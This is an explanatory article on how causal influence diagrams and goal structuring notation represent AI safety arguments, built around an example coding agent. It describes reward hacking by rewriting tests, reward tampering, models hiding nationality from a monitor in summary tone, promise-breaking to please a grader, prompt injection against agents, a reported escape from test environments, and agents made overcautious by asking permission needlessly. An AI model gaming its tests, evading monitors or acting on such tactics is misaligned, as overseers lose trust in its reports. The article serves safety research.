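# What causal influence diagrams, goal structuring notation, fault trees and bow-tie diagrams show and miss in AI safety arguments

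## Four diagrams and one example deployment

An AI safety argument is evidence-based reasoning about whether a system will cause serious harm in a particular use. Developers write these arguments before releasing a model or using it inside their own company, and outside reviewers write replies. Both groups often draw the reasoning too. Four notations for doing this are causal influence diagrams, goal structuring notation, fault trees and bow-tie diagrams. A notation is a set of symbols with rules for connecting them and, sometimes, a fixed meaning for each connection. Causal influence diagrams came from decision analysis and AI research. Engineers developed the other three for aircraft, reactors, chemical plants and similar systems.

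The safety case is the most formal kind of safety argument. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes its version of this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and divides a safety case into four parts. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. The paper's illustrative sketch concerns a general-purpose model open to anyone with a free account. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results and reports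 from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. Readers of a safety case should presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A record that the developer followed good practice is not a safety case, because it does not show whether good practice made this system safe.

A developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator decides. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs add a person appointed to argue against the case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes a dissent report in which a colleague looks for flaws in the argument, and a veto for each senior leader who reviews it.

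According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. AI developers came to them much later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". British legislators want something similar. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists pre-release safety evidence and independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in current arrangements.

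Safety cases do not transfer easily from older industries to AI. In aviation and nuclear engineering, they rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes generative and agentic AI as lacking all three. An older complaint is that safety cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the shortage of empirical evidence that safety cases work. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the developer already believed.

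One reason to diagram a safety argument is its length. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims their developers did not intend) has eight numbered claims, two of which split into numbered sub-claims. To see what happens to the conclusion if Claim 3.2 is false, a reader has to hold the structure in their head or sketch it. One reader spent most of a blog post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, working out that section.

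A diagram also lets a critic show where an argument is flawed. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research. One objection in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is that the argument misses the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research before fully automating it. On a diagram, the critic could point to where a branch for that possibility is missing. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists which notation would work best for AI as an open question.

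### A coding agent and two checks

In our example, a software company deploys a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits the company's code and runs programs. The company trained the agent in-house by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The agent earned its reward by passing automated tests, which run the new code and compare its output with the expected output.

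Every change then goes through two checks. First, an automated checker runs tests and has a language model read the change for faults. A human reviewer then reads the change and the checker's report, and approves or rejects the change. Approved changes go into production, the live system that customers use. Engineers watch production and can reverse a change that causes trouble. The feared event is a damaging change reaching production, such as one that deletes customer records or creates a security vulnerability.

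Real deployments look much like this, with more layers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how Anthropic maintains Claude Code, a coding agent whose own code is about 90 percent written by Claude. Each change goes through automated tests, an AI search for bugs and a separate security review. A classifier then rates the change's risk, which determines whether it needs zero, one or two human approvals, though changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. Changes are released gradually, and engineers can undo them quickly. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. That is a good result, but the revert figure includes only faults that someone noticed, so it leaves out undiscovered security holes.

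The example company has a human review every change, which is more cautious than some current practice. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a test version of Claude Ship, a service whose agents review and repair code and can approve changes. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*).

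### What each notation is for

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent the utilities the modeller assumes it maximises. Researchers draw one to see what the agent has reason to influence. For the coding agent, the utility would be the test score, and the diagram would show the ways the agent's decisions can affect that score.

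Goal structuring notation (GSN) sets out the reasons for believing a claim. The author writes a top claim, such as "the coding agent is acceptably safe to use on this code base", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on cited evidence. A sceptical reader can ask why they should believe what is written at each level. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

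To build a fault tree, an engineer starts from one unwanted event and works backward to the combinations of failures that would cause it. A damaging change reaches production if the agent writes it, the checker passes it, and the reviewer approves it. Each of those failures has its own causes, which the engineer adds below it in the tree.

A bow-tie diagram, named for its shape, has the feared event in the middle, with its causes fanning out to the left and its consequences to the right. Safeguards, or barriers, sit on the lines connecting the causes and consequences to the event. In the example, the checker and the reviewer are barriers on the left, and the engineers' power to reverse a change is a barrier on the right.

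These methods are not entirely new to AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) mentions earlier work that applied influence diagrams and fault trees to a scenario in which a superintelligent system takes control, and a bow-tie to the deployment of a harmful AI system. The notations can also be combined, and the example company could reasonably draw all four. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build causal scenarios with tools such as fault trees and bow-ties and feed the results into a safety case.

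### Six failures to look for

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. The coding agent's reward came from tests, so an agent could earn it by rewriting a failing test and leaving the software broken, or by writing code that gives right answers only for the inputs the test uses. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines call for agents that find and repair the flawed training environments that make this possible.

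In reward hacking, the score is a poor measure of the task. A model can also learn to pursue something other than the score, and nobody can see the difference as long as pursuing it also earns a high score. Suppose the agent learned to get its changes accepted. In training, changes were accepted only if they passed the tests, but at the company a reviewer may also accept a change because they could not follow it. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers a much worse case, in which a model that writes critical code plants vulnerabilities in it. The report allows for persistent dangerous goals, occasional ones and plain mistakes as possible causes, and rates the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

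Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. If the coding agent behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in production. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A single condition can defeat several safeguards at once, and engineers call such a condition a common cause. The checker's language model may have the same blind spots as the agent, and the human reviewer may read less carefully after seeing that the checker found nothing. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) criticizes the Claude Code process for shared blind spots, because every AI reviewer in it is Claude. In the blogger's own logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. Shared blind spots would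 produce this pattern, but another review by Claude might also have caught some of those bugs, and one developer's logs cannot establish a general rate.

Safety engineers begin by listing hazards, which are potential sources of harm, so a hazard missing from the list tends to be missing from all the later work. Feakins and colleagues think it is unclear which hazardous events belong on the list for a frontier AI system. Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases do not aim to build a comprehensive set of scenarios. An author cannot draw a hazard that nobody has thought of, but can draw a claim that the list is complete, or a marked space for whatever it omits. Anthropic's August report makes a completeness claim of this sort in prose, as Claim 7, which is that "threat modeling is sufficient".

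The last failure is pressure inside the developing organisation, where deadlines, competition or fear can lead people to weaken a safeguard or keep quiet about a problem. At the example company, a manager might tell reviewers to approve changes faster in the week before a launch. Koessler and Schuett name competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety as a particularly important source of risk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees e-mailed warnings to executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly to keep the releases on time. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* just after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. They worry that the handling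 of their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to speak, though theirs is one side of a dispute.

### Required, optional, not expressible

Each of these failures is *required* in a notation if leaving it out of a diagram breaks the rules, *optional* if the author may draw it or leave it out, and *not expressible* if the notation has no symbol for it. In a family tree, for example, lines of descent are required, birthplaces are optional, and friendships are not expressible.

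The grades describe the rules of a notation rather than the habits of its users. If the rules make drawing a failure optional, it is graded as optional even if a careful engineer always draws it, because another engineer may not. Notes in the margin do not count as symbols. A note can contain anything, so counting notes would make everything expressible in every notation.

A reader can see that something is missing from a finished diagram, but not which of three reasons explains it. First, the notation may have no symbol for it, so the author needs a different notation or plain prose. Second, the notation may allow it without requiring it, and the author left it out through ignorance or haste, or because it weakened the argument. A reviewer can then ask for it, but only if they think of it. Third, the author may have left out something the notation's rules require. A reviewer can spot that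 gap from the diagram's form alone, without knowing how AI systems fail.

The missing information may also be in a document that the diagram only cites. Feakins and colleagues explain that evidence nodes in GSN are references to data or results and contain no claims. Suppose one node in the coding agent's safety case reads "pre-deployment test report", and page 40 of that report records that the agent often said it seemed to be under test. The company has documented the problem, but a board member who reads only the diagram will not learn of it.

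## How causal influence diagrams show incentives

For decades, decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead diagram the situation of a machine-learning system trained towards some objective, to work out what the system would gain from knowing, responding to or influencing. For the coding agent, this means asking whether it would gain from interfering with its own tests.

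### Nodes, arrows and functions

Circles in a CID are chance nodes, which stand for features of the world such as the contents of a file. Squares are decision nodes and diamonds are utility nodes. Each utility node holds a number, and the modelled agent maximises the expected total. Arrows may not leave a utility node or form a loop.

An arrow into a circle or a diamond is a causal edge, which means that changing the variable at its tail can change the variable at its head. An arrow into a square is an information edge, which means that the agent knows the value at the tail when it decides. Here is the coding agent's situation, with round brackets for circles, square brackets for the decision, angle brackets for the utility, and dots for information edges:

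```
(task description) ....> [edit] -----> (code) -----> <score>
                          ^  |            |             ^
                          :  |            v             |
                          :  |      (production)        |
                          :  |                          |
                          :  +-----> (test files) ------+
                          :               ^
                          :               |
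                          :....... (original tests)
```

The agent reads a task description and the original tests, then submits an edit that can change the code and the test files. Both affect the score, and the code also affects what happens in production.

The diagram shows only which variables may depend on which. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds a background variable for each node, a function for each node except the decision, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each background variable represents whatever the modeller left out that could affect its node, and the background variables are independent of one another. A node's function calculates the node's value from its background variable and the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it).

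The decision variable has no function until the agent picks a policy, which is a function that takes what the agent can see and returns a choice. Once the policy is fixed, an analyst can calculate the expected utility, or force one variable to some value and calculate what would follow. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

### Four criteria

*Agent Incentives* gives four criteria that need only the graph.

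| Concept | Question | What to look for in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better if it saw X before deciding? | After adding an information edge from X to the decision, X carries information about the utility beyond the agent's other observations |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy choose differently for some change in X? | A directed path from X to the decision, after deleting useless information edges |
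| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it could set X itself? | A directed path from X to a utility node, after the same deletions |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent gain utility by using its decision to influence X? | A directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |

The analyst finds the useless information edges with a rule called d-separation. A route between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. If the route contains a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks it. If two arrows meet at B (A → B ← C), B blocks the route unless the agent knows B or something downstream of B. An observation is useless if the decision and the agent's other observations block every route from it to the utilities that the decision can affect. An optimal agent can then ignore that observation without lowering its expected utility.

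Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university's grade-prediction model, which takes an applicant's gender and high school as inputs. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these, so the edge from gender to the prediction is useless and can be removed. The edge from high school stays, which leaves a path from race through school to the prediction. The model therefore has a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input. That incentive disappears if the university removes high school from the inputs.

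A variable has value of control if the agent would benefit from setting it, whether or not the agent can influence it. The coding agent would benefit from setting the original tests, for example, but it can't influence them because engineers wrote them before it started. An instrumental control incentive requires both the benefit and the ability to influence the variable.

Formally, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, the expected score would change if X took the value it would have had under some other decision. This nested counterfactual leaves the actual decision's other effects unchanged.

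Suppose the score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. An honest repair makes every test pass 70% of the time, and rewriting the failing test always does. Every optimal policy then rewrites the test and scores 1. If the test files were as they would have been under an honest repair, but the code stayed as the optimal policy left it, the expected score would be at most 0.7. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the test files.

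For graphs with one decision, all four criteria are sound and complete. Soundness means that if the graph does not meet a criterion, no choice of functions and probabilities can produce the corresponding incentive. For instrumental control incentives, this holds because if no path runs from the decision through X to a utility, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility. In both cases, giving X the value it would have had under another decision does not change the utility. Completeness means that if the graph meets a criterion, at least one choice of functions and probabilities does produce the incentive, so no criterion that uses only the graph can be sharper.

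If the diagram has no such path, the incentive is ruled out whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. Suppose the company's test server discards the agent's test files and fetches the original copies before each run. A modeller who doesn't know this will keep the arrow from the test files to the score, and the diagram will allow for an incentive that doesn't exist. For this reason, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal (a means of getting reward) is absent.

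### The coding agent and its tests

The diagram has two paths from the coding agent's edit to the score. One goes through the code, as the company wants, and the other goes through the test files, so the agent may have an incentive to alter them.

If the company makes the test files read-only, the modeller can erase the arrow from the edit to the test files. No path then runs from the edit through the test files to the score, so by soundness the incentive is gone. With the invented numbers, the best expected score falls from 1 to 0.7, so the company's dashboard will look worse after the fix even though the software will be better.

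The agent would still gain from changing the test files if it could, because the arrow from the files to the score remains. The fix therefore works only if the agent actually cannot change them. If it can change file permissions, the erased arrow belongs back in the diagram.

Read-only files do not stop the agent from writing code that works only on the tested inputs. That cheat follows the same path as an honest repair, from the edit through the code to the score. A finer diagram would show that the problem is a missing incentive. It would split the code node into the code's behaviour on tested inputs and its behaviour on all other inputs, with an arrow to the score only from the first. The agent would then have no instrumental control incentive on how the code handles the other inputs, which are most of what customers will use.

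The company could also hide the tests from the agent. This would remove the information edge from the original tests to the edit, and with it the agent's response incentive on what the tests contain. An agent that cannot see which inputs the tests use would find it harder to write code that works only for those inputs.

The code affects production, but production has no arrow to the score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on production. The agent could still do damage there, because instrumental control incentives leave out side effects. For example, it might delete customer records while trying to raise its test score, even though it has no incentive to delete them. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence helps the agent gain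 utility.

### Designing against reward tampering

Reward tampering occurs when an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. The agent may tamper with the reward function itself or with the information that the function receives. For the coding agent, the tests are the reward function, so rewriting them is the first kind of tampering. Writing code that handles only the tested inputs is not tampering, because it exploits a poor reward function without changing it.

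Everitt and colleagues study tampering in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. One tile sets whether each rock earns plus one or minus one, and another does the same for diamonds. The agent flips a setting by standing on its tile. The initial settings wrongly reward rocks, but if the agent visits the user, the user corrects both settings. The CID has a path from the agent's early actions, through the later reward function, to later rewards, so tampering may be an instrumental goal. The paper then compares agents with different objectives.

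| Agent | What it optimises | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whatever reward it will receive | Sets both tiles to plus one and collects everything |
| Current reward function, planning for later changes | Future outcomes, judged by today's reward function | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The same, but planning as if today's reward function will guide all its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and gathers diamonds |
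| Direct learning | The user's real preferences, which it must infer | Visits the user as soon as possible, then pursues the right goal |
| Counterfactual | The reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and pursues diamonds |

The diagrams for the two agents that use their current reward function differ by one path, from the later reward function to the agent's later actions. The path is present for the agent that plans for changes to its reward function. Its later actions will follow whatever reward function is then in place, so it has an incentive to protect the present one. The agent that ignores later changes has no such path in its diagram, and it lets the user correct it.

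A direct learning agent and a counterfactual agent may both still have an incentive to learn more about the user's wishes, and Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could do this by forcefully interrogating the user. Direct learning also depends heavily on the designer's assumptions about how the user's behaviour reflects their preferences.

Tampering with the inputs needs different remedies. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. A suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but writing that function may be harder than writing the policy. A second remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world, since an agent that has taped up a picture of a diamond can know that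 it is only a picture. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

Most of these designs either have the agent judge the future by the present version of some variable or make its reward depend on a variable it cannot influence. The example company could do something similar by copying the tests to another machine before the agent starts and scoring its work against the copy. Like read-only files, this isolates the tests from the agent. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer designs in which the agent would gain nothing by getting around them.

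Their results are arguments about diagrams and toy grids, and they leave practical algorithms to later work. They also don't explain how to write a good reward function. A company with poor tests could follow every one of these principles and get an agent that never tampers with the tests but writes bad software.

### MONA and cheating over several steps

An agent that works for hours can cheat in stages, taking an early action that looks harmless and exploiting it later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes the incentive to do this, and uses a CID to define that incentive.

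MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its immediate reward and all later rewards in the task, which are often discounted, so a set-up move earns credit for the cheat it makes possible. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that make sense to the overseer beforehand.

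The theorem concerns an agent's incentives when it chooses a single action. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on the state the action immediately produces, on every later state, and on every reward from that point on. A MONA agent has one only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval score. The proof applies the path criterion. In ordinary training, a path runs from the action through each later state to a later reward. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but the later rewards are not utility nodes for this action, so those paths no longer end in a utility node. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising to the overseer.

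In the experiment closest to the coding agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. Over ten runs of each, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial, and code that scored highly on those tests but badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. MONA's models earned less reward in training but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers had to tell the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

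A second experiment used loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass nationality to itself through the tone of the summary. In one pair with identical finances, the summary of the English applicant sounded more doubtful than that of the Welsh applicant. The monitor caught almost nothing, and penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, performance fell sharply for the ordinary models but not for the MONA models. The researchers ran each method five times.

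The third experiment was a grid world in which an agent earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box to score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

These results fit the diagram well, as does a further test in which MONA failed. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate in the loan task with the result of letting a frozen copy of a model finish the job. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy. Approval depended on what happened after the action, which restores a path in the diagram from the action through a later state to a utility.

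Another experiment shows that a path in the diagram makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee it. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude across a series of auctions, since both would profit if they let each other win at low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including encoding their price limits in the digits of their bids, but went back to competing. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup.

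MONA does not help with cheats that take one step, such as writing code that works only for the tested inputs. Removing the incentive for longer cheats does not guarantee good behaviour either, because a short-sighted agent may still take the first step of one if that step happens to earn an immediate reward. The agent also learns only strategies its overseer can follow, so it will miss other good ones. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

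### Agents that draw their own diagrams

In the work so far, researchers draw the diagram and the agent never sees it. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent draws a CID of its own task before acting. The agent adds nodes and edges through a software library, and a checking function looks for loops and disconnected parts. The system then turns the diagram into text and puts it in the agent's prompt, with an instruction to consider the consequences of each action. The agent can revise the diagram after each step.

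The researchers compared this with earlier prompts that tell the agent to think about safety. With GPT-4o as the agent, the refusal rate on risky smartphone tasks rose by 54 percentage points to 80 percent. On harmful coding tasks, it rose from 31 to 47 percent, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 54 to 42 percent. On a broader set of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose by 13 percentage points to 87 percent.

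Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared partway through the task. In one smartphone task, for example, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and only the message history shows that the friend is planning a theft. Without revision, the agent refused only 37 percent of the smartphone tasks. On the coding tasks, revision made almost no difference.

The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, so some of the safety gain may come from the extra reasoning rather than from the causal diagram. It also made some agents less useful on harmless tasks, partly because they asked permission before reading text messages. The agent reads the diagram as a structured list of consequences and never applies the path criteria. The quality of that list depends on the model that writes it. In tests where an attacker hid instructions in a message or post, GPT-4o resisted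 seven out of ten attacks with the diagram and one out of ten without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted one out of ten with the diagram and none without it, and the attacker's text sometimes caused it to add false nodes to its diagram.

### What the criteria take for granted

The criteria describe optimal agents. A real agent may never discover a cheat that the diagram permits, or may cheat where it gains nothing. As an example of the second case, Farquhar and colleagues say that if a developer instils a character in a model, the model may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

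The graph also has to be right, and data about the system's behavior may not reveal an error. Carey gives an example in which an agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, a variable W copies D, and the utility is W + D. The correct graph has an arrow from W to the utility, and the agent has an instrumental control incentive on W. But since W always equals D, someone could write the utility as 2 × D and leave that arrow out. Both graphs predict the same results for every policy the agent could adopt, but only the first shows the incentive. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene on W or know how the system works. Engineers often know this because they built the agent and its objective. The example company can look up which files its test server reads.

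Another assumption is that there is only one decision, but the coding agent may take hundreds of actions on one task. A modeller can treat its whole policy as a single choice, but then the diagram will not show which action set up a cheat. For some graphs with several decisions, Carey leaves open the problem of finding a complete criterion for which observations matter. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends SCIMs to decisions that recur over time, and to agents with limited memory that do not form beliefs rationally. Its framework covers one agent at a time, so it still could not model the coding agent, the checker and the reviewer together as agents.

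Even when all the assumptions hold, the criteria don't show how large an incentive is or how likely the agent is to act on it. The path through the test files looks the same whether cheating adds 0.3 to the expected score or 0.0001. Carey regards this as a serious gap in his own work, because many safety questions depend on how strongly one thing responds to another. The strength is also hard to estimate. An instrumental control incentive involves comparing what happens under the agent's decision with what would have happened if one variable had followed from a different decision. No experiment can observe both at once, so data may not settle the comparison without further assumptions.

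Carey also argues that few people have used these concepts in experiments because they require causal knowledge that is hard to get. To stop a recommender system from manipulating its users' preferences, for example, a designer needs either the system's own model of how it changes those preferences or data on how they would change naturally. A theorem by Richens and Everitt suggests that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it copes well with enough different changes to that environment. Carey replies that real systems are not that general, and that whatever they have learned is spread across a huge number of weights, where designers cannot easily read it. He advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than start with the concepts and look for uses.

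### Does the model pursue the score?

In the coding agent's diagram, the test score is in the diamond because training rewarded it. If the agent instead learned to get its changes accepted, acceptance belongs in the diamond, and a path runs from the edit, through how well the reviewer understands it, to acceptance. The agent may then have an incentive to write changes that the reviewer cannot follow. Making the test files read-only does not affect this incentive, and the original diagram does not show it.

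Finding out what a model pursues takes experiments. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the preferences of their grader, the automated process that scores their output, when these conflict with the preferences of users or developers. In ordinary training these preferences mostly agree, so behaviour alone does not show whose preferences a model follows.

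To separate them, the researchers changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers, say, single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies write different code, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. They used training rather than a prompt partly because a model might recognise such a prompt as a test. They checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, with mixed results for the model trained to please users.

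The main experiments used four checkpoints (saved stages) from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and uneven on the other two. The models' preferences between the other parties changed much less.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

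A CID of that training setup could have the same grader and arrows at both checkpoints. The experiment measures how far the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants, which someone drawing the diagram has to assume. It also gives some support to putting the grader's verdict in the diamond, at least for late checkpoints of this run on tasks like these. Reward hacking also made models more responsive to the grader's preference. On a simple choice of coding style, the average shift towards that preference was 33 percentage points for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to reward-hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

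The results do not carry over directly to models with safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They cannot rule out that some feature of the invented documents favoured one party. The method also does not distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other aim. Those two models would need different diamonds in the diagram and would behave differently once nobody was grading them.

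Defenders of CIDs can accept all this and still argue that the diagram at least exposes its assumptions to challenge. In their work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues had to assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, that it carries no information about what will happen next, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. Each assumption corresponds to a set of missing arrows. They write that these assumptions "would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling", and that the design could fail in practice if any of them were false. For instance, if other agents can see an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

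The reply holds for anything the author has drawn. The coding agent's diagram has seven nodes and so 21 pairs, 13 of which have no arrow between them. A reviewer can ask whether each of those 13 pairs should have one, though it would take experiments on readers to show whether reviewers do this in practice. For example, no arrow runs directly from the edit to the score, but an engineer who knows that the test server reads a settings file the agent can edit will see that one should. A reviewer can also point to the diamond and ask for evidence like that of Højmark and colleagues. But the person who reviews the agent's code is not in the diagram, so checking the 13 pairs would not lead anyone to ask whether the agent has a reason to confuse that person.

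## How goal structuring notation ties claims to evidence

The causal influence diagram (CID) of the coding agent shows that the agent may gain from altering its tests, but it contains no claim that the agent is safe and no evidence for one. Goal structuring notation (GSN) is for setting out such claims and the evidence for them. Its arrows usually link a claim to the reasons the author offers for believing it, unlike arrows in a CID, which mean that one thing can affect another.

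Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue. A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body, maintains the rules, and their current version is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

### Six elements and two kinds of arrow

| Element | Shape | What it holds |
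|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy, or a reference to a document that does |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
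| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for a goal, its wording or a strategy |

A "supported by" arrow has a solid head. It can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An "in context of" arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond beneath a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has deliberately left that part of the argument unfinished.

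An author who draws two goals supporting a third asserts that the two together are enough to establish it. The author can add a strategy between them to explain the step, but it is optional and does not change the assertion. Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

### A goal structure for the coding agent

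*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump to show the usual way to build a goal structure. The safety case writer states the top claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, gives the basis for that strategy, and writes the sub-claims it calls for. The writer then repeats these steps for each sub-claim until reaching claims that evidence can support directly. The pump's hazard log, a running list of its known hazards, has three entries: blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. The strategy is to address each hazard separately, so the top claim gets three sub-claims.

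The same steps give this structure for the coding agent:

```
G1  The coding agent is acceptably safe to use on this code base
 |     context C1: the company's definition of "acceptably safe"
 |     context C2: description of the agent, the checker and the review
 |
S1  Argue over each hazard in the hazard log
 |     context C3: the hazard log
 |
 +-- G2  The risk of a change deleting customer records is acceptable
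 |    +-- G5  The checker catches nearly all such changes
 |    |    +-- Sn1  Checker test report
 |    +-- G6  Reviewers catch nearly all such changes
 |         +-- Sn2  Report on a review trial with planted faults
 |
 +-- G3  The risk of a change creating a vulnerability is acceptable
 |    +-- Sn3  Security test report
 |
 +-- G4  The risk of a change taking the service offline is acceptable
           (undeveloped)
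```

G marks a goal, S a strategy and Sn a solution. A board member can quickly see that nobody has argued for G4 yet and that G3 rests on a single report.

### What the arrows leave out

When the company draws G5 and G6 under G2, it asserts that the two are enough to establish G2. Suppose the checker and the reviewers each catch 95 percent of record-deleting changes. About one such change in 400 gets past both if their misses are independent, but one in 20 does if they miss exactly the same changes. The diagram looks the same in either case, because G5 and G6 are equally true in both.

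The diagram also doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Sn1 is one circle whether the checker's test used ten planted faults or ten thousand, and the number is given only in the report.

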